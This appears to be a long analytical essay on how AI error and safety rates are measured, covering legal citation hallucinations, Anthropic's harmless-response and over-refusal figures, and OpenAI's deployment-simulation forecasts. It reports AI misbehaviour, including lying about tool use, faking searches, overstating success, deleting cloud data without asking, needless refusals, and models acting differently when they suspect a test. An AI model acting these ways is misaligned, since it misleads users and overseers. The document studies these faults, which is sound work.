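| Do the cases say what the filing claims? | Fails | Fails |

The correction made the filing harder to fault. A search for the quoted words would have exposed the original version in seconds, but someone had to read the decisions to find the remaining problem. Both versions were hallucinated by the Stanford definition, but neither would have raised the citation hallucination rate that Liu and colleagues measured for ChatGPT, which covers only missing and mismatched cases.

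The lawyer chaired the AI subcommittee at his firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. The court fined him $2,500 and did not sanction the firm. The Fifth Circuit imposed the same fine in *Fletcher v. Experian* on a lawyer who had filed a reply brief with several hallucinated citations and then answered the court's questions evasively, according to *Fifth Circuit Sanctions Opinion Gives Practical Advice for AI Use* (Coale, 2026).

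### Whether people check less as errors become rarer

Users may not check an answer that sounds right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people's confidence in models' answers was a poorer guide to whether the answers were right than the models' own confidence. When the researchers chose explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The evidence for this improvement was very strong in two of the three experiments (Bayes factors above 100) and moderate in the third (6.48). Bayes factors measure the strength of the evidence for a difference, not the size of the difference.

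That suggests people miss some errors because the wording hides the model's uncertainty. It is only indirect evidence about lawyers, whose main safeguard is opening the source. Magesh and colleagues cite research on *automation bias*, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, in warning that a real citation can make a wrong answer look reliable.

If users check less as a tool improves, the number of errors they miss will fall more slowly than the tool's error rate, or even rise. Suppose the error rate drops from 10% to 1%, and users who missed 20% of the errors now miss 60%. Missed errors fall from 2% of answers to 0.6%, a reduction of 70% instead of 90%. Even if these users stopped checking, they would miss errors in only 1% of answers, which is still fewer than before. But a careful user who at first missed only 2% of the errors, or 0.2% of answers, would miss five times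 as many after they stopped checking.

Skipping citation checks can look sensible to a busy lawyer. At $300 an hour, a five-minute check of one citation costs $25. If a fake citation always led to a $2,500 fine and had no other cost, checking would pay only when more than 1% of citations were fake. If checks catch 95% of fakes, a lawyer whose tool invents 2% of its citations would check them and let 0.1% through, while a lawyer with a better tool that invents 0.5% would skip the checks and let all 0.5% through. If a fake cost $39,000, checking would pay at any rate above about 0.06%, so the lawyer with the better tool would also check, and 0.025% would get through.

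Some evidence from the courts fits this argument. Liu and colleagues report that lawyers have told judges they lacked the time to check AI-generated citations. Output from specialised tools sometimes goes unchecked too. *Commit or Abstain?* describes filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that in April 2026 another federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel. These cases show that some lawyers don't check AI output, but they don't show that lawyers check less now than when the tools were worse.

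Liu and colleagues also found that the number of court filings known to contain fake citations kept rising after ChatGPT's rate of fake citations had fallen about twentyfold. Less checking could explain the increase, but so could wider use. Newer models also put more citations in each document and draw them from less familiar cases, which take longer to verify, so a lawyer who checks as diligently as before could still miss more fake citations.

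However, the number of cases in Charlotin's database fell during 2026 while, by his account, models and tools improved. Lawyers therefore probably did not relax their checks enough to let as many fakes reach the courts as before. Heavier sanctions may have made them more careful. Courts also catch some subtle errors. In 2025, a Texas judge dismissed a motion because at least six of the cited cases said something different from what the lawyer had claimed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Texas Judge Hints at Sanctions Over Attorney's AI Mistakes* (2025).

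Dahn reports that lawyers told Westlaw before its AI tool launched that they would never trust an AI answer without reading the sources. He argues that even if only 1% of answers contained errors, users would need to check every answer. Lawyers' predictions about their own behavior are weak evidence of what they do under a deadline. A better test would give groups of lawyers the same tool with different numbers of planted errors, then compare how many sources each group opened and what share of the errors it missed.

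## Anthropic's harmless-response rates

Other people may catch a hallucination, as when a judge or opposing lawyer notices that a cited case doesn't exist. But someone who asks a chatbot for help with a crime and gets it has no reason to complain, so developers can't count on users to report harmful responses. Instead, developers test for them before release by sending the model requests it should refuse.

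In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, Anthropic describes two sets of single requests. It measures the harmless-response rate on requests that are harmful or clearly break its usage policy, and the over-refusal rate on acceptable requests about the same sensitive subjects. Both sets cover 16 policy areas in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Anthropic doesn't say in its account of the test who or what graded the replies, but with this many areas and languages it was presumably a model.

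Anthropic ran both sets twice. The first run used the model without added instructions, as developers get it through Anthropic's API. The second added a near-final version of the system prompt for claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site. Neither run included the real-time probes and later monitoring that Anthropic applies to its released products.

| Model | Harmless, no system prompt | Harmless, claude.ai | Over-refusal, no system prompt | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
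|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% (±0.73) | 99.53% (±0.08) | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% (±0.16) | 98.54% (±0.14) | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% (±0.15) | 99.20% (±0.07) | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% (±0.21) | 99.54% (±0.07) | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 97.09% (±0.20) | not offered there | 0.03% | not offered there |

Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 has the lowest harmless-response rate of the five models, but on claude.ai it is nearly tied with Fable 5 for the highest. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, Fable 5.1 failed on about 53 without a system prompt and about 5 with the claude.ai prompt. Opus 5 failed on about 37 without a system prompt and about 15 with the claude.ai prompt. A developer who adds no safety instructions would therefore get fewer harmful responses from Opus 5, while a claude.ai user would get fewer from Fable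 5.1.

The system prompt also made Fable 5.1 refuse about 3 in 1,000 acceptable requests, when it had refused none before. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the mix of requests. If people sent 100,000 requests on sensitive subjects and 1% were harmful, the prompt would prevent about 49 harmful responses and cause about 337 needless refusals, or about seven for each harmful response prevented. Most people would accept that if the harmful responses were bomb recipes, but fewer would if they were mostly tips on injecting drugs more safely.

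### The drop on illegal substances

Without a system prompt, most of the gap in harmless-response rates between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 came from requests about illegal substances, with smaller contributions from disordered eating and targeted violence. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical detail. In one case it declined to name a dose for injection, then gave specific advice on how to make an injection safer.

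Many of these replies discouraged drug use, but Anthropic counted them as failures because they included procedural detail. It says it deliberately grades this test conservatively to see a wider range of possible faults. That is sensible for a developer looking for things to fix, but it makes 94.67% hard to interpret as a measure of harm. Advice on safer injecting might spare a regular user an infection or help a beginner get started. Anthropic doesn't say how many failures were of this kind, so readers can't subtract them.

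It also doesn't publish a separate rate for illegal substances, but the overall figures allow a rough estimate. Fable 5.1's overall rate was 1.67 percentage points below Opus 5's, and illegal substances accounted for more than half of that gap, or at least 0.83 points. If all 16 areas count equally, Fable 5.1's rate for illegal substances must be more than 13 points below Opus 5's (0.83 × 16).

The problem has affected more than one release. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic had already said that the model's replies were longer and more detailed than desirable in some harm-reduction contexts. Three weeks after Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 also had a slightly lower harmless-response rate on single requests than Opus 5, again mainly because of requests about illegal substances.

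### OpenAI's safe-completions

A test that only checked for a refusal might have passed the reply about injections, since it refused the request for a dose. Researchers at OpenAI had made a similar point about training a year earlier, in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, August 2025). Earlier ChatGPT models learned to judge the intent behind a request and then either comply fully or refuse outright. This works for openly malicious requests but not for *dual-use* ones, which a student or an attacker could make in the same words. For instance, a general explanation of how a disease spreads is safe to give to both, but a detailed laboratory procedure might not be.

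Safe-completion training scores the reply instead of judging the person's intent. The reward is a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, so an unsafe reply gets a low reward however useful it is, and a bare refusal gets a lower reward than a safe, helpful answer. For a dual-use question, the model therefore learns to give the general explanation and leave out the dangerous steps.

OpenAI used this method for GPT-5. Yuan and colleagues counted unsafe replies and graded how much harm each could do. They found that safe-completion training made models safer on dual-use requests and more helpful overall, and made the remaining failures less severe.

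Anthropic also bases its harmless-response rate on the reply, so a model that refuses and then helps anyway fails. But Anthropic didn't grade failures by severity. If it had, it could have separated advice on injecting drugs cleanly from, say, instructions for making a drug, and readers could have seen whether Fable 5.1's extra failures were mostly mild.

Severity grades would probably have the same problems as in the medical studies, where graders disagreed and severe errors were rare. Safe-completions also carry a risk, because a model that gives partial answers has more chances to include a detail it should have left out than one that refuses.

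### One average over 16 areas

An overall rate may not show where a model fails or how badly. In this invented example, testers send two models 250 harmful requests in each of 16 areas.

| Area | Harmful requests | Model A's failures | Model B's failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal substances | 250 | 100 | 4 |
| Biological weapons | 250 | 4 | 100 |
| Other 14 areas | 3,500 | 56 | 56 |
| All areas | 4,000 | 160 | 160 |
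| Harmless-response rate | | 96% | 96% |

Both models have a harmless-response rate of 96%, but model A fails on 40% of the requests about illegal substances and model B on 40% of those about biological weapons. If a failure on weapons is 1,000 times as bad as one on drugs, B's failures in these two areas are about 24 times as harmful as A's. The factor of 1,000 is arbitrary, and people presumably ask about drugs far more often than about weapons, which would narrow the difference. But under any reasonable choice of weights, the two models would be equally safe only by coincidence.

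Averages can also hide changes in individual areas. If a new model's rate fell by 15 points in one area and rose by one point in each of the other 15, its overall rate would stay the same.

The Fable 5.1 card provides some of the detail needed to guard against this, including separate single-request results for four subjects. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1's harmless-response rates were 99.90% for child safety, 99.30% for suicide and self-harm, 95.69% for disordered eating and 99.67% for elections. The elections figure comes from a separate set of 300 harmful requests, so it amounts to one failure. All four rates are above the overall 94.67%, so the model's weakest areas must be among those without a separate figure.

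Anthropic tests the model's knowledge of biological weapons separately instead of judging that danger by the overall harmless-response rate. It also runs classifiers that block dangerous exchanges. The harmless-response rate is better understood as a check on ordinary misuse across many subjects.

The overall rate worked as a check because the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 led Anthropic to the fault in replies about drugs. The gap was 1.67 points, more than twice the wider of the two error margins, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Sixteen separate rates would each have been based on fewer requests, and with that many comparisons, one or two would probably have differed by chance.

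Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, so their results without those safeguards should match. Their rates of 96.94% and 97.09% are within each other's error margins. These margins account only for chance variation, not for grader mistakes or a poor choice of requests.

The over-refusal rate would reveal a model that refused everything. Anthropic's policy experts also read transcripts in each area and describe what they find, including faults that a percentage would not show.

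How prominently a developer reports bad results also matters. According to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, outside researchers objected that the card disclosed several safety regressions, including in handling self-harm risks, but gave them little prominence beneath a reassuring headline. In the executive summary of the later Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic calls the results mixed and acknowledges that the model gave undesirable responses to harmful requests somewhat more often than the company's recent models did.

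### Single requests and whole conversations

Anthropic also tests how models behave over a whole conversation. Its policy experts specify an imaginary user's persona, goal and tactics. Claude Opus 4.6 then plays that user in a conversation with the model being tested. The *appropriate-response rate* is the share of conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout.

| Fable 5.1 | Single requests, no system prompt | Conversations, no system prompt | Single requests, claude.ai | Conversations, claude.ai |
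|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 99.30% | 60% (±14) | 100% | 94% (±7) |
| Child safety | 99.90% | 84% (±6) | 99.98% | 100% |
| Elections | 99.67% | 90% (±5) | 100% | 88% (±6) |

The two figures for suicide and self-harm, 99.30% and 60%, do not necessarily contradict each other. The gap alone does not establish that 60% is the more accurate figure, or that the model's responses get worse as a conversation goes on.

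Conversation length alone can't explain the gap. If each reply had a 0.7% chance of being harmful, independently of the others, a model would get through ten replies without a failure about 93% of the time (0.993¹⁰). That figure would fall to 60% only after about 73 replies. The chance of failure may well rise as a conversation goes on, and Anthropic's reviewers noticed that the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. But the two tests also differ in difficulty and in how failure is defined.

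The simulated user is a harder test than a single request because it can respond to what the model writes. It can reveal its purpose gradually or present a harmful request as academic work. In conversations about violent extremism, Fable 5.1 was slightly more likely than Mythos 5 to speak as an extremist when the user described this as an academic or historical exercise.

A conversation can also be held to a broader standard than a single reply, which passes if it didn't facilitate the harm. The conversation has to satisfy a *rubric*, a list of criteria written for its risk area. According to *Section 8*, a summary of an earlier Anthropic card, graders of suicide conversations looked at whether the model referred the person to crisis services and how it presented its role as an AI. A model could fail either criterion without having helped anyone hurt themselves.

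The expert review of Fable 5.1 describes faults that a test of facilitation could miss. The model sometimes acknowledged that self-harm can bring relief, which implied that it works as a way of coping. It sometimes validated a user's fears about seeking help, or mildly amplified their bad experiences with crisis services. These remarks always came in replies that discouraged self-harm and pointed the person towards human support, but Anthropic considers them undesirable regardless of context.

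The 60% and 99.30% rates are shares of different sets of cases, judged by different criteria. The first does not mean that the model encouraged self-harm in four conversations out of ten, and the second is not evidence that it handles nearly all conversations with suicidal people well. For the same reason, Anthropic warns against comparing conversation scores across subjects. For example, rates of 84% for child safety and 60% for suicide don't establish that the model handles child safety better.

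Comparisons within one column and one subject are more reliable, but they are based on few conversations. If Anthropic used the usual formula, a margin of error of 14 points at 60% implies about 50 conversations. That would mean 20 failures without a system prompt and 3 on claude.ai, a difference much too large to be chance. Fable 5.1's lead over Mythos 5, which scored 54%, would be only three conversations. Fable 5 scored 58%, four points above Mythos 5, although they are the same model.

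The claude.ai result may slightly overstate the model's safety. After reviewers found the remarks about self-harm bringing relief, Anthropic added wording to the system prompt that steers the model away from them. That is a proper use of test results, but a prompt written to fix faults found in one set of conversations may do less to prevent other faults. In conversations about elections, the rate was two points lower with the prompt, although that difference is well within the margins of error.

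Developers who build on the API have to supply similar instructions themselves, as Anthropic urges them to. The 60% rate is therefore more relevant than the 94% rate to a company making a companionship app, at least until it has written and tested its own prompt.

Even a detailed rubric needs a threshold for what counts as harmful. Anthropic replaced its conversation test for influence operations, which are coordinated campaigns to mislead the public, with 16 new scenarios that each produce ten conversations. Partial help towards a harmful outcome now counts as harmful, even if the model doesn't complete the request. In one conversation, the model helped with the legitimate messaging for a social media campaign but declined to write the posting schedule and fake account histories that would have made the accounts look like independent people. Whether that response was appropriate depends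 on how much the messaging alone would have helped the campaign.

### Why the cards do not form a trend

Anthropic publishes a new card every few weeks, and the table lists the headline rates from four of them side by side. The Opus 4.1 figure comes from that model's card, the Opus 4.5 figure from the November 2025 card, and the Mythos Preview figure from *Section 8*.

| Card | Model | Harmless-response rate | About the test |
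|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 98.76% | English only, with some new policy areas and prompts |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.78% | Almost no failures left to find |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 97.84% | Illegal substances added, graders changed |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | Seven languages, no system prompt |

The failure rate in this table rises from 0.22% in November 2025 to 5.33% in September 2026, but Claude did not necessarily become 24 times as likely to help with harmful requests. Part of the rise may be real, since Fable 5.1 did worse than its predecessors on the same test. However, those predecessors scored between 96% and 97.1% on that test, so most of the apparent rise since Opus 4.5 comes either from models released before Fable 5.1 or from changes to the test. The cards don't contain enough information to separate these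 two causes.

The November score of 99.78% gives a developer reason to change the test. A model with that score fails on about 2 of every 1,000 harmful requests, too few to show whether its successor is any safer. Researchers call a test *saturated* when nearly every model scores close to 100%. Developers can still use a saturated test to detect a large drop in safety, but no longer to measure improvement or find faults.

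Anthropic's next Opus card, published in February 2026, introduced harder safeguard tests. Two months later, the Mythos Preview card added illegal substances as a test area, which later caused most of Fable 5.1's drop. In that card, Mythos Preview scored 1.4 points below its predecessor. Anthropic also changes its tests for reasons other than saturation. In the Sonnet 5 card, it said it had updated its conversations about tracking and surveillance to keep up with new threats and user tactics.

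The conversation scores are even harder to compare. For suicide and self-harm, *Section 8* gives 64% for Opus 4.6 and 94% for Mythos Preview, and links the improvement to updated graders. The Fable 5.1 card then gives 54% for Mythos 5, a drop of 40 points between two models released two months apart. Some of the drop may be real, because the researchers quoted by Simula also saw a decline in how Mythos 5 handled self-harm risks. But a different set of conversations or a stricter rubric could produce a drop of that size even if the models behaved the same way.

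Scores can shift even when the description of a test stays the same. In the Fable 5.1 card, Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of harmful coding requests in a test with 61 prompts, each run ten times. A month later, Anthropic (2026) gave the same model's rate as 88.5% on its Transparency Hub. The difference, about 11 of 610 replies, is small, but it is larger than many of the gaps between models that readers might try to interpret.

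Figures within one card largely avoid this problem, because Anthropic retests older models each time. Sometimes neighbouring cards also seem to use the same test. For disordered eating, Opus 5 has the same 96.89% rate in the Fable 5.1 card and in Anthropic's summary of the Opus 5.5 results. Fable 5.1's 95.69% can therefore probably be compared with Opus 5.5's 95.64%, which would mean the two models do about equally well on these requests.

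Anthropic released Fable 5.2, the successor to Fable 5.1, and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The card for these models raises another difficulty for comparisons over time: models are getting better at noticing tests. cheema's LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) highlights a result from Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, in which researchers examine a model's internal workings as well as its replies. Mythos 5.2 showed signs of treating the situation as a test and letting that affect a choice it made in 43% of the audit's transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

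The audit is separate from the harmful-request tests, and many of those requests are so blunt that a model should refuse them whether or not it suspects a test. cheema complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how suspecting a test changes the model's behaviour, in either direction. If models behave more carefully when they suspect a test, a harmless-response rate could rise from one card to the next partly because the newer model was better at recognising test questions.

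## OpenAI's forecasts of harmful responses in real use

A harmless-response rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmlessly. It doesn't show how often the model gives harmful responses in everyday use, when most people are asking about recipes, homework or code. OpenAI's system cards give scores on a challenge set built from real conversations that earlier models handled badly, and OpenAI warns that the error rates on this set don't represent average traffic. Recent cards also forecast how often a new model will break OpenAI's content policies once people are using it.

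The two can differ greatly. The table shows results for GPT-5.4's reasoning version from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI.

| Type of content | Unsafe replies on the challenge set | Unsafe replies in real use, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
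| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 |

The failure rate for harassment was about 330 times as high on the challenge set as in real use, but this ratio doesn't hold for every subject. GPT-5.4 failed more often on graphic violence than on sexual content in the challenge set, but in real use unsafe sexual content was eight times as common as unsafe graphic violence. The rate in real use depends on both how often people ask for such content and how often the model provides it.

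Challenge sets are better at showing whether a model has improved. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives both kinds of results for the October 2025 update to ChatGPT's default model.

| Subject | Failures on the challenge set | Reduction on the challenge set | Estimated reduction in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 73% to 8% | 89% | 65% |
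| Suicide and self-harm | 23% to 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50% to 3% | 94% | about 80% |

Both measures improved for all three subjects, although two of the gains looked larger on the challenge set than they were. The initial failure rate of 73% is less alarming than it looks because OpenAI had built the set around cases where its existing models were falling short.

### How the forecasts work

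OpenAI calls its forecasting method *deployment simulation*. It published the details in June 2026.

1. OpenAI draws a random sample of users' messages from recent ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed. It keeps each conversation up to the sampled message and discards the rest.
2. The new model writes its own reply to that message.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI wasn't already tracking.
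4. A grading model checks each reply for every tracked behaviour, following fixed instructions. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, OpenAI runs the same grader on the new model's real replies and compares the result with the forecast.

Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 for a cruel message to send to a colleague. The simulation deletes GPT-5.2's reply and has GPT-5.4 answer instead. If it does this for 100,000 conversations, most of them ordinary, and the grader flags 25 of the new replies for hate, the forecast is 25 per 100,000.

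A model is less likely to recognise these conversations as a test because they are real. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether conversations came from tests. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests.

The simulation covers only one reply, so unlike Anthropic's tests with simulated users, it can't show how a conversation would develop with the new model. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments but found that this didn't meaningfully improve the forecasts.

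The sample is also limited to ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues excluded Temporary Chats, conversations with file attachments, employees' conversations, and everything from ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and the coding tool Codex. Someone planning a crime may well prefer a Temporary Chat or opt out of sharing data. If so, harmful responses would be more common than forecast. The check after release wouldn't reveal this, because it excludes the same traffic.

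### How accurate the forecasts were

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues compared forecasts with real rates for the reasoning versions of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven were types of prohibited content, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as lying about tools. The median error was a factor of 1.5. If the real rate were 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 7 per 100,000.

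A developer deciding whether to release a model particularly wants to know whether harmful responses will become more common. Nine categories had challenge-set scores, which allowed 27 comparisons across the three releases. In 13 of these comparisons, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of the 13, and the challenge set did so in 7.

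Three of the challenge set's six misses were for extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the set could not show a change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenge set in 7 of 10. In the 14 cases where the real rate changed less, the challenge set was right in 9 and the simulation in 8.

The simulation had no overall advantage over assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2. It was closer to the real rate in 11 of the 20 categories, and its average score was no better. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. That second comparison favours the simulation, because assuming no change is bound to be wrong in categories chosen because they changed, and nobody knows before release which those will be. However, a developer who assumes no change will never foresee an increase.

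The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4.

| Flagged replies per 100,000 | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

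The simulation correctly forecast that lying about tools would triple. Its largest error was on *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The real rate was 21 times the forecast, while a forecast of no change would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real ChatGPT, such as in how tools respond. They estimate that without those differences the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. That is encouraging, since making a simulation more realistic is easier than predicting what users will ask. The automated audit would also have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 introduced it, although Williams and colleagues established this only afterwards.

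A forecast that is too low is usually worse for a safety claim than one that is too high. Eight of the 11 forecasts for prohibited content from GPT-5.4 were too low, and two were too high.

"Fabricated facts" is the category closest to hallucination, but it counts only replies where the model's reasoning indicated that the information was untrue. GPT-5.4's rate of about 0.3% is therefore not a hallucination rate, because it leaves out honest mistakes.

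OpenAI registered its forecasts before GPT-5.4's release, then revised them after release but before looking at the results. It later corrected two mistakes, both of which had made the simulation look better than it was. With the corrections, the simulation beat forecasts based on the challenge set in six of nine categories instead of eight. The rates for a single model typically varied more from week to week than between one model and the next, so small differences between models are hard to interpret.

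### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't use ChatGPT's private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests the same method on WildChat, a public collection of 1 million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. The users agreed to have their conversations published in return for free access.

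Sheahan and Carroll took about 100,000 of these conversations and had five newer OpenAI models each write a new final reply. They graded the replies in 19 categories and compared the results with rates in real use. The forecasts were off by a factor of roughly three on average. In a similar comparison, Williams and colleagues found that forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations.

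That is a good result for old conversations, about two thirds of which have at most two user messages. It is enough to distinguish a common fault from a very rare one, but not to detect a 50% increase. Predictions based on WildChat were correct about which of two models would do better about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

WildChat was much less useful for *agentic* behaviour, in which a model uses tools to carry out a multi-step task. Errors in the six categories most relevant to such work were about 37 times as large as in the others. This figure uses raw ratios, which can become huge when a behaviour barely appears in one of the samples. That is presumably why the overall average is still only about three.

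Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies. They gave each model 10,000 prompts and used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. They compared the ranking with published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long conversations to draw out serious misconduct, such as deception or resistance to oversight. Eleven models appeared in both rankings, which put 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order.

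The two tests ranked the models almost identically, although one used brief, mostly everyday chats and the other used elaborate invented scenarios. That would be very unlikely if an overall score depended mainly on the choice of prompts, so the agreement is some of the best evidence in favour of aggregate scores. A buyer with only one such score could reasonably expect it to give some indication of how a model behaves elsewhere.

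It is less clear what the two scores have in common. They may both reflect a general tendency to behave safely in both everyday chats and high-stakes situations. Or Petri's overall score may depend mostly on ordinary faults, such as hallucination and poor judgement about when to refuse, in which case the agreement is little evidence about rare, serious misconduct. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. If newer models do better on both tests, that would also produce much of the agreement. A different judge gave almost the same ranking, but that judge was another OpenAI model, so the result doesn't rule out favouritism towards OpenAI's models.

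### Simulating work with tools

Replaying agentic work is harder than replaying a chat because the new model may try to delete files or send messages, which on live systems could cause the harm that OpenAI wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools, using the original conversation, a copy of the code and records of earlier tool responses. A judge compared pairs of real and simulated sessions and mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without the extra material, the figure was 11.6%.

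OpenAI used this approach before releasing GPT-6 Astra, replaying 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and grading any misbehaviour by severity.

| Share of tasks flagged | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Severity 1 or 2, such as overstating success | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Severity 3, such as deleting cloud data without asking | 0.135% | 0.063% |

A single rate for all misbehaviour would have been about 20% for Sol and 14% for Astra, a reduction of about 30%. The more serious actions fell by 53%, from 73 cases for Sol to 34 for Astra. Neither model had any cases at severity 4, the highest level.

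These simulations were easier to recognise as tests than the chats. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. When OpenAI looked only at tasks where neither model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. The comparison covers OpenAI's own engineers, who may use the models very differently from customers.

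### From a rate to a number of replies

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three models OpenAI introduced in July, would break the harassment policy. The real rate for GPT-5.4 was 63.4 per 100,000, but OpenAI changed its simulation between the two models, so these figures don't show a sevenfold improvement.

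In the card, OpenAI forecast that Sol would produce about as much prohibited content overall as GPT-5.5. Only two categories differed significantly. Prohibited sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and bad responses on mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. Either difference could be due to chance, because OpenAI used a lenient significance threshold and did not correct for testing several categories at once. The forecasts cover only text conversations.

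OpenAI also reported that it couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, again because the simulation had changed. For that release, OpenAI lost one of the method's main advantages over a challenge set, the ability to check a forecast against real use.

A rate as low as 8.6 per 100,000 can still mean many harmful replies:

**harmful replies per day = replies per day × harmful share**

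The most recent message count is from August 2025, when ChatGPT users were sending more than 3 billion messages a day and OpenAI expected to reach 700 million weekly users, according to Newsio's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to hit 700 million weekly users* (2025). IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026) reports an interview in which an OpenAI executive said ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by November 2026.

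| Assumption | Messages per day | Replies breaking the harassment policy |
|---|---|---|
| Same volume as in August 2025 | 3 billion | about 258,000 a day |
| Same number of messages per user, with 1.2 billion users | about 5.1 billion | about 440,000 a day |

The second estimate could be too low, since OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up. But both estimates assume that Sol answers every message, although ChatGPT uses several models and OpenAI has since released newer ones. They also assume that the excluded conversations resemble the rest, that the grader is right, and that no other safeguard blocks the reply. If the forecast is off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the first estimate could be anywhere from about 172,000 to 387,000.

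These forecasts also don't measure how many people are harmed. A reply that breaks the harassment policy might be an insult that two friends laugh at or a threat that someone sends to a former partner, and both count equally in the forecast.

Even harms too rare to forecast can occur many times a day. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, much as the rule of three would suggest for samples of this size. At 3 billion messages a day, a fault at that limit would occur 15,000 times a day. A fault that occurred once in 10 million messages would occur 300 times a day, and a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss it. OpenAI therefore still uses adversarial tests to look for rare, severe failures.

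### Shares of users and shares of messages

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how often ChatGPT users showed signs of serious distress. The estimates describe what users wrote, not how well the model responded.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (also includes suicidal thoughts and implicit signs) |
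| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The share of users is larger than the share of messages because one worrying message is enough to count a person, whatever else they send that week. The August 2025 figures work out at about 30 messages per user per week. At that rate, 10,000 users would send 300,000 messages a week, of which 30 would show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Seven people would send those 30 messages, about four each.

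Someone planning crisis services would want the number of people, while someone testing the model would want the number of messages it has to handle. A headline writer could make the same problem look seven times as large by reporting the share of users instead of the share of messages.

The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* multiplied the shares of users by the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT then had. The result was about 560,000 people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning. With 1.2 billion users, the same shares would give 840,000 and 1.8 million, but the shares may have changed as ChatGPT reached new users. The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

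Signs this rare are also hard to measure because even a very low false-alarm rate can distort the result, as it can on Vectara's leaderboard. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of these conversations, and that small changes in method can alter the figures significantly.

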